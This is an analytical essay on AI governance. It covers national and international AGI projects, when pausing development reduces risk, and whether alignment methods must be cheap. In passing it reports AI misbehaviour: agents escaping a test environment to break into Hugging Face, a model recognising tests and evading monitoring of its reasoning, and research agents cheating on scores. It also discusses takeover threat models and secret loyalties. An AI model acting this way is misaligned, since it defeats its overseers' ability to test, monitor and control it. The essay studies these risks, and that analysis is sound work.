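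In Barnett and Scher's scenario, the project's likely aim is a decisive strategic advantage, a military lead so large that no other country could resist. Rivals would have good reason to interfere before the project got that far. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. Defending against such attacks would take time that the project could otherwise spend on alignment.

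Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which the project could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states obtain dangerous AI.
3. The race leads to war.
4. Progress stalls because of limits on hardware or software.
5. The project builds misaligned AI and loses control of it.
6. The AI does not deliver a decisive advantage, for example because it cannot overcome nuclear deterrence.
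7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government cannot bring itself to use it.

If the risks were independent, a project with a 90% chance of avoiding each failure would avoid all seven less than half the time. The 90% figure is invented, and the real risks are surely connected, but the example shows why solving alignment alone would not make the plan succeed.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under both a national project and continued private development with little regulation. They rate the national project as better only on misuse, where the risk is low instead of high. They rate it as worse on war and permanent authoritarian rule, where the risk rises from medium to high. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt. Still, their reasoning on alignment is hard to dismiss. A rushed project has time to solve only the easiest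 safety problems, and it may not notice the others.

A government project with military aims could still spend on safety. War on the Rocks says that American nuclear policy requires weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control", and that nuclear-armed states work hard to keep them in official custody. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their models widely. A publicly funded project could keep its strongest models locked up without losing customers. But physical custody protects better against thieves than against the AI system itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment by themselves, and War on the Rocks concludes that AI will be much harder to keep under control than nuclear weapons. Governments have spent heavily on nuclear safety when they knew what to guard against, but this is weaker evidence that they would wait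 a year for research into whether a model was hiding its goals.

A national project could reduce these dangers by not trying to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher suggest that it might instead pursue one specific strategic capability, or use AI as ordinary workers to strengthen the economy. If its leaders decided that the race was too dangerous, they would have fewer domestic developers to stop, and they could use the organisation to enforce a halt. But they might have to give up the power the project had brought them.

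### Who could object?

An aligned system serves its operator, so better alignment gives more power to whoever controls a national project. Forethought's main objection to merging the companies is that very few people could have that control. With no competitor selling similar systems, the project could keep its strongest AI for itself. Its leaders could also more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person, because fewer outside experts would be able to find it.

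The heads of AI companies already make some of these decisions without a democratic mandate. War on the Rocks points out that an American president, unlike a chief executive, faces voters and possible impeachment. A national project would bring AI development under those checks, but it would remove the check that comes from developers being independent of the government. In 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company over military use of its models, and courts found this unlawful. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and sue because it was a separate company. Officials in a government laboratory would have found it much harder to do either.

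Competition also brings some scrutiny that a single project would lose. Companies have reasons to expose faults in one another's models, and outsiders learned about OpenAI's pauses partly because OpenAI announced them. A classified project could keep such failures secret, and any evaluators embedded in it would report to the same government that wanted it to succeed.

The project's designers could restore some of the competition and outside checks that a merger removes. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, having the project publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But a government could drop these rules and keep its monopoly, without the risk of failure that a company faces when it ignores its customers. Forethought had seen no plan robust enough to prevent a government from dropping the rules.

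Forethought guesses that centralising development would do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very unsure. Events in 2026 strengthened the arguments on both sides. Forethought had thought it feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing among western companies, but by December 2026 no law or agreement limited their pace, so keeping the companies separate looks worse than it did in 2024. But the fear of concentrated power looks better founded after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, which the government ordered while it still had several independent companies to deal with.

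### A laboratory that several states control

An international laboratory might keep the advantages of a merger without giving one government all the power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers a design modeled on Intelsat, the consortium of states that built the first global communications satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

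Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Non-member countries that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought hopes that the resulting monopoly would let the project slow down, and says that even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

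The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, the other founders 15% between them, and the rest of the world up to 33%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, choosing the company that builds it and setting limits on the AI's values would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass these decisions. The other members could therefore block a release that the United States wanted, but they could not outvote it to impose a pause.

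Two other parts of the design could make a pause more likely. Members would have to adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, so one government might find it hard to weaken a strict policy later. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If each leader could use them alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this and suggests that each founder could instead control the switch for its own share of the chips. A country with a small share could then use its switch in protest, but this would stop only a small part of the project.

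The US government might accept some limits because it needs its partners. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the founders could share the cost of the project. But Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes itself as work in progress, only tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives and raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Its author has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. If they do, the alignment tax will be small and the main reason for such an unusual institution will disappear.

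CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, is another common model, but people use it to describe different projects. Barnett and Scher mention it as a possible exception to a worldwide halt, in which one secure, closely monitored project could continue. Its members could accept almost any alignment tax because nobody else would be allowed to compete, but governments would first have to agree on the halt. Forethought uses the name for a joint effort that studies only AI safety. Such a laboratory would reduce the alignment tax by finding more efficient methods, but it would not stop companies from racing.

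### What governments run now

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy leads the mission, and the partners include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, all of which remain independent.

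FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the project, and that companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Together, these commitments equal about a twentieth of what one peak year of an Apollo-scale project would cost today. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis work across three offices to about $468 million.

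Hardly any of this money appears to go to alignment. The department had chosen 297 projects by October, when it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes work on fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and particle accelerators. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* lists focus areas ranging from nuclear energy to critical minerals, but not alignment. The mission has teams that use AI to attack and defend its own systems, but they work on cybersecurity. CAISI's $10 million budget is one five-hundredth of what the agencies have committed to Genesis.

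Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that people overlook that it is "AI for something". That is a reasonable aim for a science programme, but it means that Genesis provides evidence on almost none of the claims about a national project, since it neither merges the companies nor decides when their models are safe. The part closest to Barnett and Scher's scenario is the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. Its role includes classified AI development, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). Gil predicted that advances in fusion and quantum computing would win over people who worry about scaling AI quickly, and said that competition with China required speed, according to *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

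On December 2, 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with the support of the European Commission. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that a public consortium will own the non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose its own projects. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing and engineering help. The seven countries are considering adding 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

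Because the laboratory doesn't depend on sales, it could take on alignment research that companies consider too slow or too expensive. Its announced topics are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, though its future leaders will choose the first programmes. The political message at the launch was about catching up, and President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The laboratory has no power over other developers, so for now it adds a small competitor without removing any.

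Other governments have asked for supervision instead of a shared project. In September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, urged United Nations members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crossed defined thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

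## Does extra time make AI safer?

A lead, an industry agreement, a law or a treaty helps with alignment mainly by giving developers more time. Time alone does not make an AI system safer. Researchers may learn something during a delay that makes later systems safer, but people are also exposed to existing systems for longer. Delay lowers the risk only if the research reduces it by more than the longer exposure adds.

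### The value of a month

In the racing model described earlier, Gan divides danger into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it grows with every month the model stays in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It grows with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

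- monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. A pause removes step hazard, the risk from moving to a more capable model, for as long as it lasts. State hazard, the risk that accumulates over time at the current level of capability, continues during the pause.

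The value of a month is the danger that one more month of delay removes. For a short pause, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives this formula:

- value of a month = (knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − current monthly state hazard

Danger again means cumulative hazard. In Gan's scenario it totals 1.39 over the 18-month takeoff, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research adds 0.086 to S. The table shows the formula's results at four points on the full-speed path.

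| When the pause begins | Later danger removed | Danger added by waiting | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| About month 16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Late in the takeoff, the current model is itself dangerous, and little danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. Pausing then makes matters worse.

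Gan assumes a rate of learning of 0.086 a month, at which a year of safety research multiplies the hazard of every later model by about 0.36. Gan chose this rate to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%, modeling the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff with computing power held constant. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

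The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how fast safety researchers learn. The same 12-month pause would leave a 57% chance of catastrophe if they learned half as fast, and about 76% if they learned nothing, which is slightly higher than with no pause. A gradual slowdown can do more harm than a pause. When safety research produces no knowledge, cutting capability research enough to finish a year late raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones.

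The value of a pause also depends on what developers do with the computing power it frees. If they give all of it to customers, Gan assumes that they learn at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. If they move it from capability research to safety research, they learn 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. Even raising safety's share of computing power twentyfold, from the usual 5% to 100%, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

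### Too early or too late

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with it. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that slowing down to study those risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails.

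The 2026 incidents support Amodei's view, since researchers can now study directly how the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved. But he runs a company that helped build these models during the years when he thought a pause was pointless, so he has an interest in believing that those years were not wasted.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made a similar case before models reached this point, arguing that a year gained just before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worth more than a year gained by slowing the field in general. Any delay gives researchers more time for work that must be done in sequence, and lets the number of researchers grow. A delay just before AGI also gives them AI assistants, which might make a year of research five to ten times as valuable, and lets them work on the kind of system that developers will use.

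This seems to conflict with Gan's table, in which the earliest month is the most valuable. But the table's first month begins when AI fully automates software engineering, long after the models of 2023. The two views are compatible if the best time to pause is after models become worth studying and before they become dangerous to keep.

Gan tests whether it would be worthwhile, during the takeoff, to wait for models that teach researchers more. The test uses a 12-month pause in which developers move the computing power they use for capability research to safety.

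- With a constant rate of learning, the best start is month 0, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.
- If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, month 0 is still best, because waiting leaves the earlier steps unprotected.
- If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, the best start moves only to month 2.1.
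- If both are true, the best start is month 9.2. The pause then cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at month 0.

Even in the case most favourable to waiting, a regulator who paused nine months too early would lose only about three percentage points. Pausing too late can lose far more. In Gan's scenario, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, which contain three-quarters of the danger. A regulator who aimed for month 14 but acted in month 17 would miss the period in which a pause helps.

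Recent experience suggests that such mistakes are likely. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the range was wide, from 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If what has already happened can surprise specialists, governments should not count on recognising the last good moment to pause. That favours pausing somewhat early, provided the models are already good enough to learn from.

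### Who does the research during a pause?

If a pause came late in AI development, AI systems would probably do most of the safety research. Progress would then depend on how capable a model the research managers dared to use, whether they could check its findings, and which projects they chose. Managing the research well could therefore matter more than the length of the pause.

As an invented example, suppose one model makes safety research five times as fast and carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year of use. A stronger model makes it 20 times as fast but carries a 2% chance per year. Four years with the weaker model produce as much research as one year with the stronger one. A team that learned to monitor the stronger model well enough to use it safely would therefore gain as much as diplomats who extended a one-year pause to four years, and the team's task might be easier.

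The argument depends on models considerably speeding up safety research before they become dangerous. If they become dangerous first, managers have no model that is both safe and useful, and only a longer pause for human researchers helps. A longer pause also gives managers time to understand the models they are using. The argument matters less if AI is bad at the most important research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on work that is easy to score. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small open model (roughly two to seven billion parameters). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model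 for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

The researchers guarded against several shortcuts. An agent could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the safety benchmarks, and the researchers rejected it if it clearly damaged general ability. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

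The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150.

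This comparison gives the agents an advantage. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but in a real pause the main concern would be cheating that monitors miss.

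Still, the study shows that agents can do useful alignment work when somebody has already built a good test. Having several tests was important because methods the agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

Much alignment research has no such test. For example, nobody can yet measure how well a proposed method would detect hidden goals in a system smarter than its examiners, so researchers have to judge which proposals are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models make that judgement. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

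The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other human researchers would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Most models were close to chance, including some that were excellent at general tasks.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test gives little evidence of which models judge better. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with people. Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The human standard is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. The models had no chance to discuss anything, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in procedure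 instead of judgement.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar weakness in AI research more generally. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the topics researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches they used. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, judged that the models' ideas trailed the published papers most in their chance of success. Ideas that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably not overlooked opportunities.

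Together, these studies suggest that AI labour would add less research to a pause than its speed implies. If AI agents did half of the work 20 times as fast as people, and people did the other half at their usual speed, a one-year pause would produce slightly less than two years' worth of research. To get more, developers would have to turn more alignment work into problems with reliable tests, or train models with better judgement.

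### What can delay make worse?

Computing power keeps growing during a pause. If it doubles every six months, a developer that stops for a year resumes with four times as much and can advance faster than before. This is a milder version of the dry tinder objection to Plan A.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if the developer learns nothing from safety research, because the extra computing lets it pass through the dangerous levels more quickly afterward. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that each step up is equally dangerous at any speed. If moving faster makes a step more dangerous because developers have less time to notice problems, the faster restart could cancel the benefit.

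Regulators could avoid the problem by also limiting research after the pause. With four times as much computing power, a developer can keep its old pace of capability research using an eighth of that power instead of half. The rest can serve customers or go to safety. But if the pause just expires, companies that are still racing will decide how to divide their computing power.

A second objection is that people can still misuse existing models during a pause. Gan's state hazard leaves this risk out because it covers only loss of control. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 full attempts, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. One attempt took little more than five hours and cost about $50. The model ran without its public safeguards, and nobody was defending the network,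 so real targets would be harder.

A halt to training would leave that model in use. The institute also expects that open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, and nobody can recall those once people have downloaded them. During a pause, defenders could repair their systems, but attackers could also learn what existing models can do.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even a short delay can mean that people with such diseases die before a cure arrives.

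Gan estimates the loss to ordinary customers, using invented values for the quality of AI services. The safest plan in the paper devotes all computing to safety for a year, then repeats the full-speed path while putting all spare computing into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A second plan starts with 7.5 months of safety work. Under it, customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of the value they would have received in the first two years. At the assumed rate of learning, the chance of catastrophe is 2% under the first plan and 8% under the second.

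Either sacrifice looks small if the alternative is a 75% chance of catastrophe. But if developing AI at full speed carried a 5% chance, the 12-month pause that Gan used to set the rate of learning would reduce it only to about 2%. People who agree on what would happen during a pause could therefore still disagree about whether lowering the risk by about three percentage points is worth a year of lost cures and services.

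### How would anyone know that the time had helped?

Developers need tests that can detect a dangerous model to tell whether a pause is working. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR challenged Anthropic's methods but accepted its conclusion.

METR's agreement that the risk is low supports pausing soon, because using low-risk models for another year adds little danger, as in the first row of Gan's table. Its doubts about Anthropic's methods are a problem for any pause. If tests cannot distinguish a well-aligned model from one that hides its goals, researchers could spend a year on methods that don't work and never find out.

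The tests are also becoming harder to trust. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

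This uncertainty affects how long a pause would have to last. Gan considers a cap on monthly risk that would delay development by 12 months at the assumed rate of learning. The same cap would delay it by 25 months if researchers learned half as fast, and by 52 months if they learned a quarter as fast. Gan also assumes that a rival would need roughly a year to catch up. If researchers learned at less than 57% of the assumed rate, no rule could both keep the risk under the cap and limit the delay to a year.

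A government that sets the length of a pause in advance has to guess how fast researchers will learn. It could instead wait for good test results, but then it has to trust the tests. Developers could spend part of the pause improving them, for example by training models to have hidden goals and checking whether independent teams can find them. A low detection rate would be a good reason not to resume development, though a high one would not prove that the same methods work on stronger models.

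## Should alignment researchers still insist on cheap methods?

An alignment method that takes a year to apply is useless to a developer that can delay for only a month. But researchers choose their projects long before anyone knows how much delay a lead, a law or a treaty will allow. Under the competitiveness requirement, they don't have to guess, because they accept only methods that developers could use in a race without falling behind. A researcher who relaxes the requirement is betting either that developers will have more time than a race allows, or that no such method will work.

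### Greenblatt's five plans

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, set out five plans for preventing an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from humans. Greenblatt orders them by the political will behind them, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to prevent a takeover. Plans C and D aim at a handoff, when developers let AI systems do most further AI and safety research with little human checking.

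| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | How developers use the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years | They invest heavily in safety while capabilities rise slowly |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years | They concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its lead | Two to nine months | They work on misalignment, then make a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff |
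| D | A small team inside the company cares | Almost none | The team uses limited computing power to get safety research out of the models and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | None | The few who care try to create political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These estimates already account for the safety work each plan allows, so moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by about 38 percentage points.

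Even so, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. Plan A would remove the most risk, but he thinks it is unlikely. Under Plan E, hardly anyone at the companies would use new safety research, so persuading people comes first. Plan D was roughly the situation when he wrote, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plans C and D, the outcome depends heavily on company staff and leaders, who can act without waiting for a treaty.

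In 2026, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted a rough roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume a lead of one to 12 months. The company keeps advancing until its models are just capable enough to automate AI and safety research. It then pauses, spends most of its lead making those models trustworthy, and hands the research over to them with some time left. The models need that time to align their own successors without letting a rival overtake them. An earlier pause would leave the company with weaker models, which speed up safety work less. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows this plan. Any alignment method for Plan C has to fit into those few months, alongside everything else the company must do.

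### A rule for comparing methods

A simple rule multiplies three estimates:

- value of a method = chance that developers can afford its tax × risk it removes if they use it × chance that the research succeeds

In an invented example, method X delays a developer by a month and lowers the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points, while method Y delays it by a year and lowers the risk by 30 points. Research on the two methods is equally likely to succeed. If the research succeeds and developers can accept a month's delay with probability 0.8, X lowers the risk by an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Y lowers it by 30 points times the probability that they can accept a year's delay, so Y is the better choice only if that probability is above 8/30, or about 27%.

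If they aren't, the answer can change completely.

| Chance that research on X succeeds | Chance that research on Y succeeds | Y wins if the chance of affording a year is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% | Y cannot win |
| 25% | 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |

Two researchers who agree about the politics can still disagree about which method to study, because one of them thinks the method with a low alignment tax will probably fail. Someone who gives that method a 10% chance of working, and a method that requires a year's delay a 50% chance, should work on the second even if the delay is very unlikely.

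The rule compares single projects, but a field can pursue both. Suppose both succeed, and developers have a 20% chance of being able to spare a year and a 60% chance of being able to spare a month but not a year. They would use Y in the first case and X in the second, so the expected reduction in risk is 0.2 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 points, compared with 8 for X alone and 6 for Y alone. Once X exists, adding Y is worth 4 points, while improving X to remove another 3 points without taking longer is worth only 2.4. Y can therefore be the better project to pursue after X, even though it is worth less alone, and a field in which nearly everyone works on methods that take little time may be neglecting methods like Y.

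The rule overlooks that developers do not adopt every method they can afford. In 2026 Anthropic received the highest overall score for safety practices from the nonprofit SaferAI, at 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%. At least one competitor already pays for each of those practices, so cost alone probably does not explain why the others leave them out. The rule should therefore consider the chance that developers will actually use a method, which is lower than the chance that they can afford it. This makes the small teams of Plan D more valuable, because even a cheap method needs someone to get it into a training run.

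### Why cheap methods keep their value

Any arrangement that allows a year's delay also allows a month's, so developers can still use a method that needs only a month if politics goes better than expected. If politics goes worse, they can't use a method that needs a year.

Cheap methods can also spread without an agreement. In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, a leading company that has solved alignment still has to deal with its rivals. If the solution is cheap, the leader can share it and rivals will probably use it. If it is expensive, rivals that are racing hard will refuse it and probably lose control of their own systems. The leader then has to stay ahead of them while using an expensive method that they don't use, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them.

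The roadmap also considers a company that lets its rivals overtake it while it devotes everything to safety research they could use. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation" and doubt that chief executives would allow it. The rivals also might not apply the research properly, and would be even less likely to if doing so delayed them by a year.

When an agreement exists, it is easier to keep if the alignment method delays developers less. A company that secretly skips a one-month procedure gains only a month on the others, instead of the year it would gain by skipping a one-year procedure. Christiano makes the related point that leading developers who are willing to invest in safety can survive with a method that sets them back by about as much as they are ahead, so a more competitive method requires a smaller lead.

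Cheap methods would also help if a deal collapsed, but only if they took little time to use. In the dry tinder scenario, where Plan A breaks down in 2033 and an intelligence explosion takes about two weeks, developers would have no time for X or Y. They could still use a method that was already part of their training process and added, say, 5% to its computing costs. Researchers who want their work to remain usable after a deal collapses should therefore worry more about a week's delay than about a few percent of extra spending.

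### What if no cheap method works?

These advantages don't matter if every cheap method fails. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and previously a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed that possibility with Tom Reed in June 2026. He said the leading companies plan to combine training models to have good character, having models help supervise one another, and monitoring them closely. The companies can do all three and still compete. Irving thinks the combination could work, but he sees no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. He expects models to change significantly when they become better than the people supervising them.

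His doubts come partly from experience. Around 2022, DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. After the team trained it to write poetry too, it still behaved well when answering questions but would write viciously racist poems. Developers could notice that failure and change the data, but they might not get a second attempt if a superintelligent system's good behaviour failed to carry over to a new situation.

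Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic. In comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that anyone can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and expects people who use AI assistants to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. If he is right, Y is no better than X unless it abandons those methods. Soares prefers a full shutdown, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to convince world leaders to stop.

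A less drastic argument is that a method's alignment tax can shrink with practice, as InstructGPT's delay did. If researchers had to show from the start that a method was competitive, they would reject some methods that later work could have made competitive. It makes more sense to require this of the finished method than of the first version.

Methods with a large alignment tax also give governments something to require. Under a cap on risk like the one Amodei proposes, a regulator that faced a dangerous model and had no reliable remedy could only approve the model or halt it. If Y were available, the regulator could make every developer take the extra year and then let them continue. Irving thinks a pause of at least a few months might let developers use algorithms two to ten times slower than usual. Someone would have to develop those algorithms before the pause began.

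A method's existence could therefore change the odds that developers will have time to use it. If the chance of a year's delay is 20%, Y is worth 6 points, which is less than X. But legislators may be more willing to order a delay when they know what developers will do with it. If that raises the chance to 30%, Y is worth 9 points, which is more than X. Nobody knows how large this effect is. The American state laws suggest that legislators like to require things that somebody has shown to be possible, but the requirements in those laws are all cheap to meet.

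Research can also raise the odds by showing that a cheap method fails. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to find out where popular approaches fail. A convincing negative result could give governments a reason to slow development and companies a reason to drop an unsafe training method. This research imposes no tax on developers, so even researchers who insist on competitive methods can support it.

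The difficulty with relaxing the requirement is that, as Christiano pointed out, researchers tend to underestimate the alignment tax of methods they like. The rule does not solve this, because all three of its factors are guesses, and someone who favors Y can win the argument by raising one of them from 20% to 30%. A researcher could guard against this by writing down at the start which arrangement would make the method feasible, how much time it would allow and how likely it is. The description would need to be specific enough for others to dispute, such as "The United States and China will verify a two-year slowdown before 2029" rather than "Governments will coordinate."

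### Did 2026 make costly methods a better bet?

Political will grew in 2026. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo took the statement and the favourable response from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the companies were turning away from Plan D.

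*AI 2040* labels its plans with Greenblatt's letters, with small changes. Its Plan D is to race as fast as possible, and it adds a Plan S, to shut down AI development. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to an August interview with Lawfare.

The rule can be applied to these odds by assuming that every plan except D allows at least a month's delay and that only A, B and S allow a year. Before the incident, the chance of having a month was 70%, so the chance of having a year had to be at least 23% for Y to match X. Plan A supplied 15 points, which left about eight for Plans B and S. After the incident, the chance of having a month rose to 80%, so Y needed a 27% chance of a year. Plan A supplied 18 points, which left about nine for Plans B and S. The change in the odds of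 Plans A and D therefore did not help Y relative to X, because a month's delay also became more likely. Y gained on X only if Plans B and S became more likely too. Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained three, so the other seven went to other plans, and any that went to Plan C helped only X.

Later events point mostly to Plan C. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays of about a month when they paused, but no company has accepted a delay of a year. Neither the White House Accord nor the reported terms of the talks between Washington and Beijing would provide one. The incoming Congress might pass a law that would, which is more likely than when Greenblatt wrote but still uncertain.

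Irving offers a reason for more optimism. He thinks fewer than ten people, mainly heads of companies and national leaders, could slow development if they all agreed. A small group can change course quickly, and the chance of a long delay could jump after one more serious incident. But he observes that the chief executives don't want to hear arguments that their own company should slow down alone.

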